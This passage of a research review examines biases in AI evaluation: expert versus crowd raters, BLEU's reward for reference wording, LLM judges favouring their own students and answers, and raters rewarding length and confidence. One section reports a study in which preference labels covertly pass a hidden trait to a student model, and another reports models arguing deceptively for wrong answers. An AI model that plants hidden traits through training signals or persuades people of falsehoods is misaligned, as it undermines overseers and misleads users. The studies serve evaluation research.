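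SummEval, a benchmark of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles, allows a better-controlled comparison. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) found that one crowdworker's ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, but the experts' average correlated with the crowd's at only 0.01 to 0.07. The crowdworkers agreed well with one another, so noise can't explain their low correlation with the experts.

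The crowdworkers' ratings depended on the article but hardly on which of 16 systems had summarised it, so they would be useless for ranking the systems. The experts and crowdworkers also worked under different conditions. The experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores in the second round, which raised their agreement coefficient from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers' coefficient was 0.49, higher than the experts' in the first round.

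### Which pool the judge models resemble

Jha also had three judge models compare the MultiPref responses. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict regardless of which response came first, it agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority.

| Judge model | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
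| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three confidence intervals exclude zero. On the full set of comparisons, which Jha had chosen in advance as the main analysis, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the intervals touch zero.

Jha first attributed the judges' lean towards the crowd to noise in the labels. If that were right, more consistent judges would lean more. But the judge with the largest lean was the least consistent. It reversed its choice on 44.6 per cent of comparisons when the responses swapped places, compared with about 24 per cent for the other two, so Jha withdrew the explanation. Three judges are weak evidence against it, because three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six. As another explanation, Jha suggested that developers train open models largely on crowdworkers'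 preferences, but the sources of these models' training data are unknown.

Judge models' scores can also match experts' ratings more closely than crowdworkers'. On SummEval, Narayanan found that the largest judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd's. Across six sizes of the same model, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while agreement with the crowd never exceeded 0.06. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested two other judges in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, and these also agreed moderately with the experts on every criterion except fluency. On fluency they disagreed with the experts more than chance would produce, possibly because the judges' instructions penalised formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

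### Comparisons with a checkable answer

Neither Jha's study nor Narayanan's shows that experts are right where crowdworkers are wrong. That would take questions whose answers anyone can check.

Translation quality can be checked fairly objectively, because a reader of both languages can point to a mistranslation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers and professional translators rate the same translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. For English into German, the professionals ranked the three human translations in the top three places, while the crowdworkers ranked them first, second and fifth. For Chinese into English, the professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, while the crowdworkers ranked them second and seventh. Three professionals rated each segment but only one crowdworker did, so some of the difference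 may be noise.

A separate group of professionals marked individual errors, and every human translation again scored better than every machine translation. In German, the weakest human translation lost 0.57 points per segment to serious errors, and the best machine translation lost 0.94. This supports the professional raters' ranking, although the people who marked the errors belonged to the same profession and may have shared its conventions.

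SummEval's consistency ratings are also meant to measure something a reader can check, which is whether the summary contradicts the article. The two pools' consistency ratings correlated at 0.006, so at least one pool must have been measuring something else. The experts look more reliable, because their ratings separated the systems and did not depend on which article was summarized. Nobody has confirmed this with an independent count of factual errors.

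In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), members of the public judged AI answers to be as valid as doctors' answers, despite the AI's low accuracy. Four experts had decided which AI answers were accurate, so if they were mistaken about an answer and the public was right, the public would be marked wrong. Researchers could use mathematical problems with known solutions, or programs that can be run, to score both groups against an answer that neither had supplied.

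## How the author of a reference answer shapes the score

A translation or a summary has many good versions, and the reference text is only the one its author happened to write. A score based on similarity to that text gives credit for the author's wording as well as for the meaning. The author was once almost always a person but is now often a language model, either because developers chose one or because a crowdworker used one without saying so.

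### How BLEU rewards shared wording

BLEU is the word-overlap score that developers have used most for translation. Let *p*₁ be the share of the output's single words that also appear in the reference, *p*₂ the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to runs of four. Then

BLEU = penalty × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where the penalty is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference.

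Suppose the reference translation of a German headline is "The bells fall silent because the churches have no money left." The table gives BLEU scores for three invented translations, on the usual scale of 0 to 100, ignoring punctuation and capitalization.

| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bells fall silent since the churches have no more money | 9 of 11 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 9 | 2 of 8 | 48 |
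| The churches have run out of money, so the bells fall silent | 8 of 12 | 5 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 9 | 32 |
| The bells fall silent because the churches have money left | 10 of 10 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 75 |

The first two translations mean the same as the reference. The second is freer, putting the cause before the effect, and scores 16 points lower than the first. The third leaves out one word, which reverses the meaning, but it gets the highest score even after a brevity penalty of about 10 per cent.

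Developers normally pool matches over a whole test set, so chance effects in single sentences largely cancel out, but a habit that runs through all the references still affects the score.

### Translators' habits

Professional translators tend to keep the word order and sentence structure of the original, and often simplify the text. Researchers call the result *translationese* because it differs from text originally written in the same language. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) suspected that references written in translationese favored machine translations with the same traits.

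They tested this on systems from the 2019 English-to-German competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. They hired linguists to paraphrase the German references. In a trial on 100 sentences, the linguists changed very little, so the team told them to change as much as they could without altering the meaning. The team suggested noting the key concepts, writing a fresh version without looking at the original, and starting the sentence at a different point. For example, the test set includes the English headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The standard German reference keeps that order, while one of the paraphrases starts with the churches' problems and ends with the bells.

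WMT's raters had scored the systems by comparing their output with the English source, so no reference had influenced the ratings. The team used Kendall's τ to measure how well BLEU's ranking matched the human one. It is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. Replacing the standard reference with its paraphrase raised τ from 0.72 to 0.79 for the 2019 systems and from 0.75 to 0.91 for the 2018 systems.

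The 22 systems of 2019 form 231 pairs, so using the paraphrased reference put only about eight more pairs in the right order. But the improvement was greatest among the best systems, where developers most need a reliable ranking. Facebook's system had the highest human rating in 2019. BLEU ranked it sixth among the seven best systems with the standard reference, and first with the paraphrased one.

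Every BLEU score was much lower with paraphrased references, and the best systems scored about 15 instead of about 44. With the standard reference, the four-word sequences Facebook's system matched most often were stock phrases, such as the German for "he said". With the paraphrase, it most often matched sequences with more content, such as the German for a 7.5-magnitude earthquake.

The paraphrases were better references even though raters found them slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100). Adding a second ordinary translation as a reference didn't help, presumably because both translators had similar habits. Using both translations gave a τ of 0.75, between the values for each translation alone.

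Freitag and colleagues also compared three systems of their own. One was trained only on sentences paired with their translations. The other two also used ordinary German text, which tends to make output more natural. One of these used a second model to rewrite its output (automatic post-editing), and the other was trained on German sentences that a model had translated into English (back-translation).

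| System | Human rating | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired sentences only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With automatic post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

The worst system scores highest against the standard reference. Against the paraphrased reference, the three systems rank in the correct order, but by margins of only 0.2 points, and with so few systems the order could be due to chance.

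Developers use BLEU to choose between designs, so a biased reference can also affect which systems they build. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2020) developed one system to do well on standard references and another to do well on paraphrased ones. Linguists rated the quality of 1,000 translations from each on a scale up to 6, and the first system averaged 4.27 and the second 4.72. For fluency, they preferred the second system's translation 63.8 per cent of the time and the first's 27.2 per cent. The second system scored 5.2 BLEU points lower on the standard references, and most developers would have discarded it.

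A paraphrased reference still reflects the habits of its writers, in this case linguists who had been told to avoid the obvious wording. It is preferable because scores based on it agree better with the ratings of people who judged the translations against the source.

### When raters see the reference

The same bias can enter human ratings if raters judge translations by comparing them with a reference. WMT's 2019 results included claims that the best systems had equalled human translators from German into English and from English into Russian, and surpassed them from English into German. The raters saw a reference only for German into English, where they used it to judge both the machine translations and a second human translation.

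In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) used BLEU to measure how similar machine and human translations were to the reference translation. The best system's output scored 35.9, while a second human translation scored 21.9. If raters rewarded similarity to the reference, the system had an advantage.

Toral then asked two professional translators and one non-translator to rank all three versions of 317 sentences against the German source. Both professionals preferred the second human translation to the machine's, one by 46 per cent to 34 and the other by 57 to 35, with ties making up the rest. They also preferred it to the reference. The 2019 raters may therefore have marked down the second human translation because it differed from a worse reference.

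But Toral also showed raters more of the surrounding text and used professionals, so removing the reference may not explain the whole change. The non-translator preferred the machine's version to the second human translation by 66 per cent to 19, even without a designated reference. The claim about Russian also failed on reassessment, although no rater had seen a reference for that language in 2019. For English into German, Toral found the machine equal to the human translator but not better.

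### What translation researchers use now

The report on WMT's 2022 comparison of metrics, cited in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* (2026), has "Stop using BLEU" in its title. Newer metrics, such as the one in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), are models trained on past human ratings to predict the score a person would give. With these metrics, a freer translation can score well without repeating the reference's words.

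Some translation metrics still use references. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models were good at ranking whole systems, but that older metrics with a reference did better on individual segments. For the next round, WMT (2026) emphasised judging translations in the context of a whole document. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the report on that round, whose title describes compact open models as competitive evaluators.

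A metric trained on ratings depends less on one translator's phrasing, but its scores reflect the raters' preferences. When the evaluator is a general-purpose language model, its own writing style may also bias its scores.

### Judge models and their students

Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, then use a strong model to judge the result. If the two strong models are the same or related, the judge may favour the new model for writing in a familiar way. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*.

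The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained three copies of each of two smaller "student" models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using a different model's answers for each copy. The three models that wrote the answers also judged the students by comparing their responses in pairs on two sets of prompts, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

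To measure favouritism, write WR(*i*, *j*) for the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of author *i*, and *A*ᵢ for the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. The preference leakage score is

½ × [(WR(*i*, *i*) − *A*ᵢ) / *A*ᵢ + (WR(*j*, *j*) − *A*ⱼ) / *A*ⱼ]

Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60 per cent against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent higher than that. If there are no ties, Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20 per cent above the average for that student, so the score is 20 per cent.

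For evenly matched students, the score is the gap between the judges in percentage points. If one student is much stronger, the same gap gives a higher score. For example, win rates of 85 and 75 per cent give a score of about 16. The score can't show which judge is biased, because one biased judge is enough to make it positive even if the other is neutral.

The scores for GPT-4o and Gemini averaged 23.6 per cent with the Mistral students and 27.9 per cent with the Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini, they were 16.4 and 21.9 per cent. But for GPT-4o and Llama they were −0.1 and 1.7 per cent, so the effect did not appear for every pair of authors. Both high-scoring pairs include Gemini, whose preferences may have been more distinctive than those of the other two models.

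The team then varied the relationship between the author and the judge, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and Mistral students.

| Author of the student's training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given the same instructions again | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, given different instructions | 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
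| A model from a different series in the judge's family | 2.8% |

Training on a judge's answers, even indirectly, therefore passes on most of the advantage. The drop to 2.8 per cent is harder to interpret because the judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker than the others. They may have shown less favouritism because they judged less consistently.

When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their own student's responses, the judges did no better than guessing. But a small classifier could tell the three students' responses apart with 82.4 per cent accuracy, so the responses did contain recognisable traces of the student that wrote them.

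To find out what the judges were responding to, the team had another model remove particular traits from the responses while keeping their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, neutralising the style reduced the score from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent, and neutralising the format reduced it to 9.8. For Llama and Gemini, the same changes reduced it only from 18.8 to about 14.5. Style accounts for some of the favouritism, but the rest could come from content or from traces that the rewriting missed.

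The score was also much lower, at 5.2 per cent, when the students learned from a model's preferences between responses instead of from text it had written. This training used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether choices alone can pass on a trait unrelated to the responses. A neutral student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote sequences of numbers, and a second copy of the model, told that it loved a certain animal, acted as judge. The researchers labelled as preferred whichever sequence gained most in probability when the judge was given that instruction. They trained one student on these labels by DPO and another on the reversed labels, then asked each for its favourite animal. The first student gave the target animal a higher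 probability than the second did on 82 per cent of questions for cats, 96 per cent for lions and 52 per cent for pandas, where 50 would mean no difference. A second round of training strengthened the effect when students imitated the preferred sequences, but weakened it under DPO. When the judge had to name its choice, as judge models normally do, the figures fell to 0, 12 and 34 per cent, so the trait did not pass on as intended. A judge already trained to love the animal did pass the trait on for lions, but not for cats. Preference labels can therefore carry a hidden trait, but so far the clearest cases depend on reading the judge's internal probabilities.

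### Separating self-preference from quality

A judge that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate these explanations. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then judged all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated every answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The statistical model is, in outline,

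judge's score = judge's leniency + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from a relative)

Self-preference, γ, is how much higher a judge scores its own answer than another model's answer with the same human score. The full model also allows for differences between the six qualities.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, mainly because it judged them unfaithful to the source material when people did not. GPT and Claude judges also favoured their relatives, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. (Leaving related judges out of an average is one remedy, which a later section discusses.)

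The effects were small, at around 0.02, when most average scores were between 0.90 and 1. But the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the same size, so self-preference could decide which model ranked first.

The estimates depend on how well the human ratings capture quality. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81 per cent of the time. If the ratings miss some real differences in quality, part of a strong judge's better work will appear as self-preference, and part of a weak judge's worse work as self-criticism. That could explain some of the contrast between GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. However, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated models.

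Newer judges show self-preference too. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that handle images and text write captions for 4,500 pictures and score one another's work. After adjusting for each judge's severity, they found that all 12 scored their own captions higher than the other judges did. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions that mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture.

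This measure compares each judge with the other judges, not with people. It shows how unusual a judge's opinion of its own captions is, but not how many points the judge adds to their scores.

Each judge scored every caption twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without. The references did not reliably reduce self-preference. With them, self-preference fell from 1.08 to 0.55 on the team's scale for GPT-4o, but rose from 1.84 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.86 to 2.62 for Molmo 7B.

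### Models that write their own tests

A language model that writes a whole test supplies both the questions and the reference answers. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the models' scores on these tests with their scores on human-made ones. To adjust for difficulty, they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of models on the same test.

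The models' relative scores were higher on their own tests, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the group's average accuracy were 60 per cent, a gain of 0.103 would equal about six percentage points.

The team then tested each possible cause separately. To test style, they had each model reword human-written questions and kept the human answers. To test subject matter, they had the model supply the questions, then had o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reword and answer them. To test wrong labels, they used human-written questions with the model's answers as the reference.

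| Source of advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Style of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| The model's own reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The separate effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap. The model's own answers account for 67 per cent of the sum of these effects in mathematics and 80 per cent in language understanding, while style accounts for 15 and 9 per cent. The answers have a large effect through shared error, since a model often repeats its own mistakes.

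Some developers still test the models that supplied the labels. *IndustryBench-MIPU* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine models extract specifications from pictures of industrial products. Five of the nine, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also produced the reference labels.

Qi and colleagues give several reasons to think the resulting bias is small. They pooled the labels of all five models, so no single model dominates. Another model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, removed 23.9 per cent of the proposed labels. Where the sales platform had verified specifications, the team used those instead. And when the models had to combine several pictures of a product, the best model found only 49.9 per cent of the specifications in the reference.

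Pooling limits the advantage of any one model, and verified values remove it where they exist, but a low score can still include a bonus. Of the final labels, 28.5 per cent were each proposed by only one of the five models, and that model gets an easy point if it repeats its answer. The audit was not fully independent, because Qwen 3.6 Plus is related to five of the tested models and also decided whether some of their answers matched the reference. The four tested models that supplied no labels are all related to Qwen 3.5 Plus, which did supply some, so the test has no model from an unrelated family to show how much the annotators gained. A more direct check would recalculate each model's score without the labels that it alone had proposed.

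### Human and model authors compared

Both BLEU and judge models can give a system a higher score for writing like a particular author. BLEU counts runs of words that match the reference translation, so it directly rewards using the translator's word order. A judge model has no such rule, but it can give higher scores to a student model that learned from the judge's answers and writes in the same style.

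The causal evidence is stronger when the reference answers come from models, because researchers can change the author at will. Li and colleagues trained copies of one student model on answers to the same prompts, changing only which model had written the answers, and then had each of those models judge the results. Freitag and colleagues had to hire linguists to paraphrase the references under new instructions, and the paraphrases differed from the originals in accuracy as well as style. Repeating their experiment with another language or group of translators would mean paying for thousands of new sentences.

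The translation studies provide better evidence about quality than preference leakage scores do. They had human ratings that did not depend on the reference, so they could show that BLEU had ranked worse translations above better ones. A preference leakage score shows that two judges disagree, each favouring its own student, but it doesn't show which student people would find more useful.

Style matters less when a question has one correct answer. Li and colleagues found the least preference leakage on mathematical questions. Yuan and colleagues found that models had a substantial advantage on mathematics tests they wrote themselves, but most of it came from repeating mistakes they had made in the answer key. Rewording the questions to remove a model's style would not correct those mistakes, so that part of the advantage would remain.

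## What human raters reward besides correctness

People who rate responses directly have no reference text to compare them with, but the writing style can still affect their ratings. Researchers test for this by changing the style of the responses and checking whether the ratings change.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to ask for a cautious, uncertain tone in some responses and an authoritative, persuasive tone in others. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of each response from 1 to 5, a second group looked for seven kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive the response was. The researchers also checked a subset for errors themselves. The table leaves out responses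 in which the model refused to answer.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 cautious responses and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so assertive responses may not contain more errors. But the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers grew from 5 points to 22, which by a rough calculation is an increase of about twice its standard error. The researchers had predicted that assertive wording would hide errors, so a check by outsiders would have been more convincing.

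Crowdworkers missed most errors even when the models had no special instruction. They were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair of responses, judging by their pay of 60 pence per pair and median earnings of over £13 an hour.

The evidence that people prefer an assertive tone for its own sake is weaker. Quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with assertiveness, but the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 per cent and tended to make the remaining responses shorter. One cautious response to a request for a sloe gin recipe included a disclaimer about knowing little about it and instructions for making ordinary gin. A rater who gives that response a low score may be objecting to the missing recipe rather than the tone.

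In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues tested whether people can judge facts separately from general quality. They showed crowdworkers some responses that answered a different question from the one shown. The crowdworkers marked these responses as factually wrong more often, although an irrelevant response is no more likely to be false. Asking annotators to judge the separable parts of a response, as Coyne recommends, may therefore not stop a bad overall impression from affecting each part.

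Factual errors also lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. One group marked the errors and another rated the quality, so the second group may have missed the errors rather than been indifferent to them. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5,000 of OpenAI's comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, along with ratings of other summaries, using GPT-4 to identify features such as invented facts. Invented facts were consistently among the least favoured features, together with excessive brevity and straying from the main point. Raters can check a summary against the original post, so they may punish factual errors when the errors are easy to see.

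### What people say they value

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared people's stated priorities with their ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, in which 1,396 people living in 35 countries first rated how important various qualities were in an AI's responses. "Helpful and relevant" and "factual and informative" scored highest, each averaging about 89 out of 100. The participants then held several conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participants rated every response from 1 to 100.

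The table shows how ratings of responses to the same prompt varied with each feature of the text, controlling for the other features and the model that wrote the response.

| Feature | Did the survey ask about it? | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Yes, as relevance | +3.69 |
| Lists, headings and bold text | No | +1.93 |
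| Freedom from defects such as repetition | Yes, as coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although the survey had no question about it. When people later compared two responses from the same model, the association was weaker, at 1.84 points, but still clear.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people rewarded the qualities they said they valued, and the result depended on the measure. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reliably give more weight to the text feature meant to represent it. But they did give higher ratings to models that other participants had found strong on that quality. The difference was just under one point out of 100 for a typical difference in priorities.

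The text features are probably too crude to show that people ignore their own priorities. The feature for "factual and informative" was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, so a response full of wrong dates would score well. People perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, but nobody checked whether the responses were correct, so the study can't show whether the longer ones contained more sound information or only appeared to.

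Participants' comments suggest that many actually wanted longer responses. By the researchers' automatic count, which missed many indirect requests, 24 per cent of participants asked for a longer or more detailed response at least once, and 7 per cent asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter responses also gave length less weight in other conversations. The median response was 57 words long, so it was reasonable to want more detail. A preference for length could be much harder to defend with current models, which often write far longer responses.

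### "Delve" and the raters' English

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. It was one of 21 words that had surged in the abstracts and that ChatGPT used more than human authors did. The journalist Alex Hern had suggested in *The Guardian* that ChatGPT's habit came from the people who rated responses during training. "Delve" was supposedly more common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where companies hired raters. This explanation is right only if the raters rewarded such words and did so because of their regional English.

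Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in collections of English from different countries and found no variety in which they were especially common. But most of these collections contain only about a million words, and "delve" appeared about once in every two million words of biomedical abstracts from 2020. If it is similarly rare elsewhere, most of the collections would contain one example or none, too few to reveal a regional difference.

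The researchers also recruited 201 people in India, since little is publicly known about who supplied the feedback for ChatGPT. Participants chose between two ChatGPT-written abstracts for the same scientific paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. In the 607 usable ratings, people slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

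In an unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to reject the word-rich abstract if "delve" was in its first sentence. They may already have associated the word with AI. If so, their choices are weak evidence of the tastes of people who rated responses before the word became notorious.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) left out "delve" and other notorious words. They had two versions of a small Llama model, one trained on human preferences and one not, continue thousands of abstracts. They scored each word by how much more often the preference-trained version used it. They then generated many abstracts from the same notes and picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one abstract rich in high-scoring words and one with few.

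One study recruited 400 people from countries where English is widely used, 90 per cent of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. After excluding nearly half for failed attention checks, excessive speed or too few answers, it had 4,039 usable ratings. Raters chose the abstract rich in words typical of language models 52.4 per cent of the time.

Juzek and Ward report the 52.4 per cent share as highly significant, but their main test treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they come from just over 200 people judging 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4 per cent only one and a half standard errors from an even split (p ≈ 0.13). The significant result they quote from this model tests whether the share differs from zero, not from 50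 per cent.

Even a preference this small would matter if it were real, because training can enlarge it, as calculated in an earlier section. But it would not support the theory about regional English, because neither study had a comparison group from elsewhere, and people in Britain or the United States might choose the same abstracts just as often. At most, the 2025 result shows that raters of the kind companies often hire have this preference.

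Juzek and Ward do not settle on a cause. Almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before language models spread, so young raters may have favoured them wherever they lived. Raters in a hurry may also treat such words as a sign of good academic writing. To test the regional explanation, researchers would need to show the same pairs to people of similar age and education in several countries, under the same working conditions.

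### Ratings without a settled preference

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, draws on survey research to explain why a rating may not reflect any stable taste.

Some answers are *non-attitudes*, which people give to be cooperative when they have no real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Similarly, one person in the PRISM data rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

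Other answers are *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever consideration is most noticeable. When a model replied neutrally to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, one participant rated the reply 87 and later 54. The reply may have seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The score contains some information about the person's values, but a different context could have produced a different score.

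Annotators can also understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may look for advice to act on. Each could rate consistently, so repeating the questions wouldn't expose the problem. Averaging their ratings would mix answers to different questions, and training a separate reward model for each person would treat a vague instruction as a difference in values.

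Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where someone's ratings of an identical response from the same model differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They picked these cases because the ratings conflicted, so the counts don't show how common either problem is. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what a person could reasonably prefer. PRISM participants often rated several responses side by side, and some may have given the same response a lower score when it appeared next to a better one.

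Ghafouri and colleagues also examine another dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated the harmfulness of English-language prompts from 0 to 100. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority label, harmful or not harmful, on 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points.

To decide who was inconsistent, the researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings, then split the annotators at the median of this ratio. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful. Removing the less consistent half would change the overall average by only about half as much, or 6 to 7 points.

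To set the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. In the detailed results, 17 prompts changed label when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The researchers did not report how many labels would change with a random half, which would show how many of these prompts were borderline.

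The filter may also remove careful annotators. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, ranging from a question about safety to a request for dangerous instructions. Someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be judging each prompt on its merits, but looks inconsistent next to someone who rates them all at 80. The higher ratings from the consistent half could therefore reflect less attention to the differences between prompts instead of more genuine opinions.

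Better evidence of instability comes from prompts that make the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of two such prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases, but were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The dataset contains only three such pairs, however. The ratings are also of prompts, so they don't measure how often people's choices between two responses are unstable.

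### Good writing or misplaced trust

Style can affect a rating without biasing it. A clear explanation is more useful than a muddled one with the same facts, and someone who asks for instructions may reasonably want them in a numbered list. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), people who preferred fact-checks written by a language model said that these articles started with the main point, used everyday words and kept a calm tone, while some of the human-written ones seemed scattered or angry. A later section discusses removing every effect of style from a score, which would also remove the credit for these merits.

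People also seem to agree more about clarity than about trust. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human scientific writing with a language model's attempts to improve it. They tended to find the model's versions clearer and more exciting, though they preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases. Some raters clearly favoured the human texts on trustworthiness and authenticity, while others clearly favoured the model's.

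A preference for a confident tone is harder to defend as a matter of taste, because readers take confidence as a sign that a statement is likely to be true. A confident tone helps them if the model is right more often when it sounds sure. Otherwise, it encourages them to believe the statement without evidence.

A preference rating alone can't show whether a reader has been misled. Researchers also need questions with known answers, right and wrong answers in each style, and a separate measure of what people believe afterwards. They must also check that changing the style hasn't changed the claim, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) provides a way to do so. Participants compared the original human-written statement of a scientific finding with a language model's rewrite and judged which expressed the claim more confidently.

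In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 63 to 69 per cent and their average confidence from 67 to 78 per cent. When the model also stated how confident it was, accuracy rose from 62 to 70 per cent and confidence from 69 to 85 per cent. A preference rating would not have shown that stating the model's confidence added more to people's confidence than to their accuracy.

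In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), models argued for correct answers in some cases and for wrong ones in others. They wrote longer messages than human persuaders did, expressed more conviction and hedged less. Over successive questions, people became less likely to follow the deceptive models but followed the truthful ones as often as before.

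These designs measure what people believe, but a rater may know that a response contains a mistake and still prefer it, perhaps because the rest is much clearer. Researchers could detect this by asking raters to choose between two responses, telling them which statements are false, and asking them to choose again. Those who keep their first choice are expressing a taste or accepting a trade-off, while those who switch had probably been misled. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers rated each response without being told what errors the researchers had found, so we don't know how many would have changed their ratings.

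## Whose judgements and dialects reward models favour

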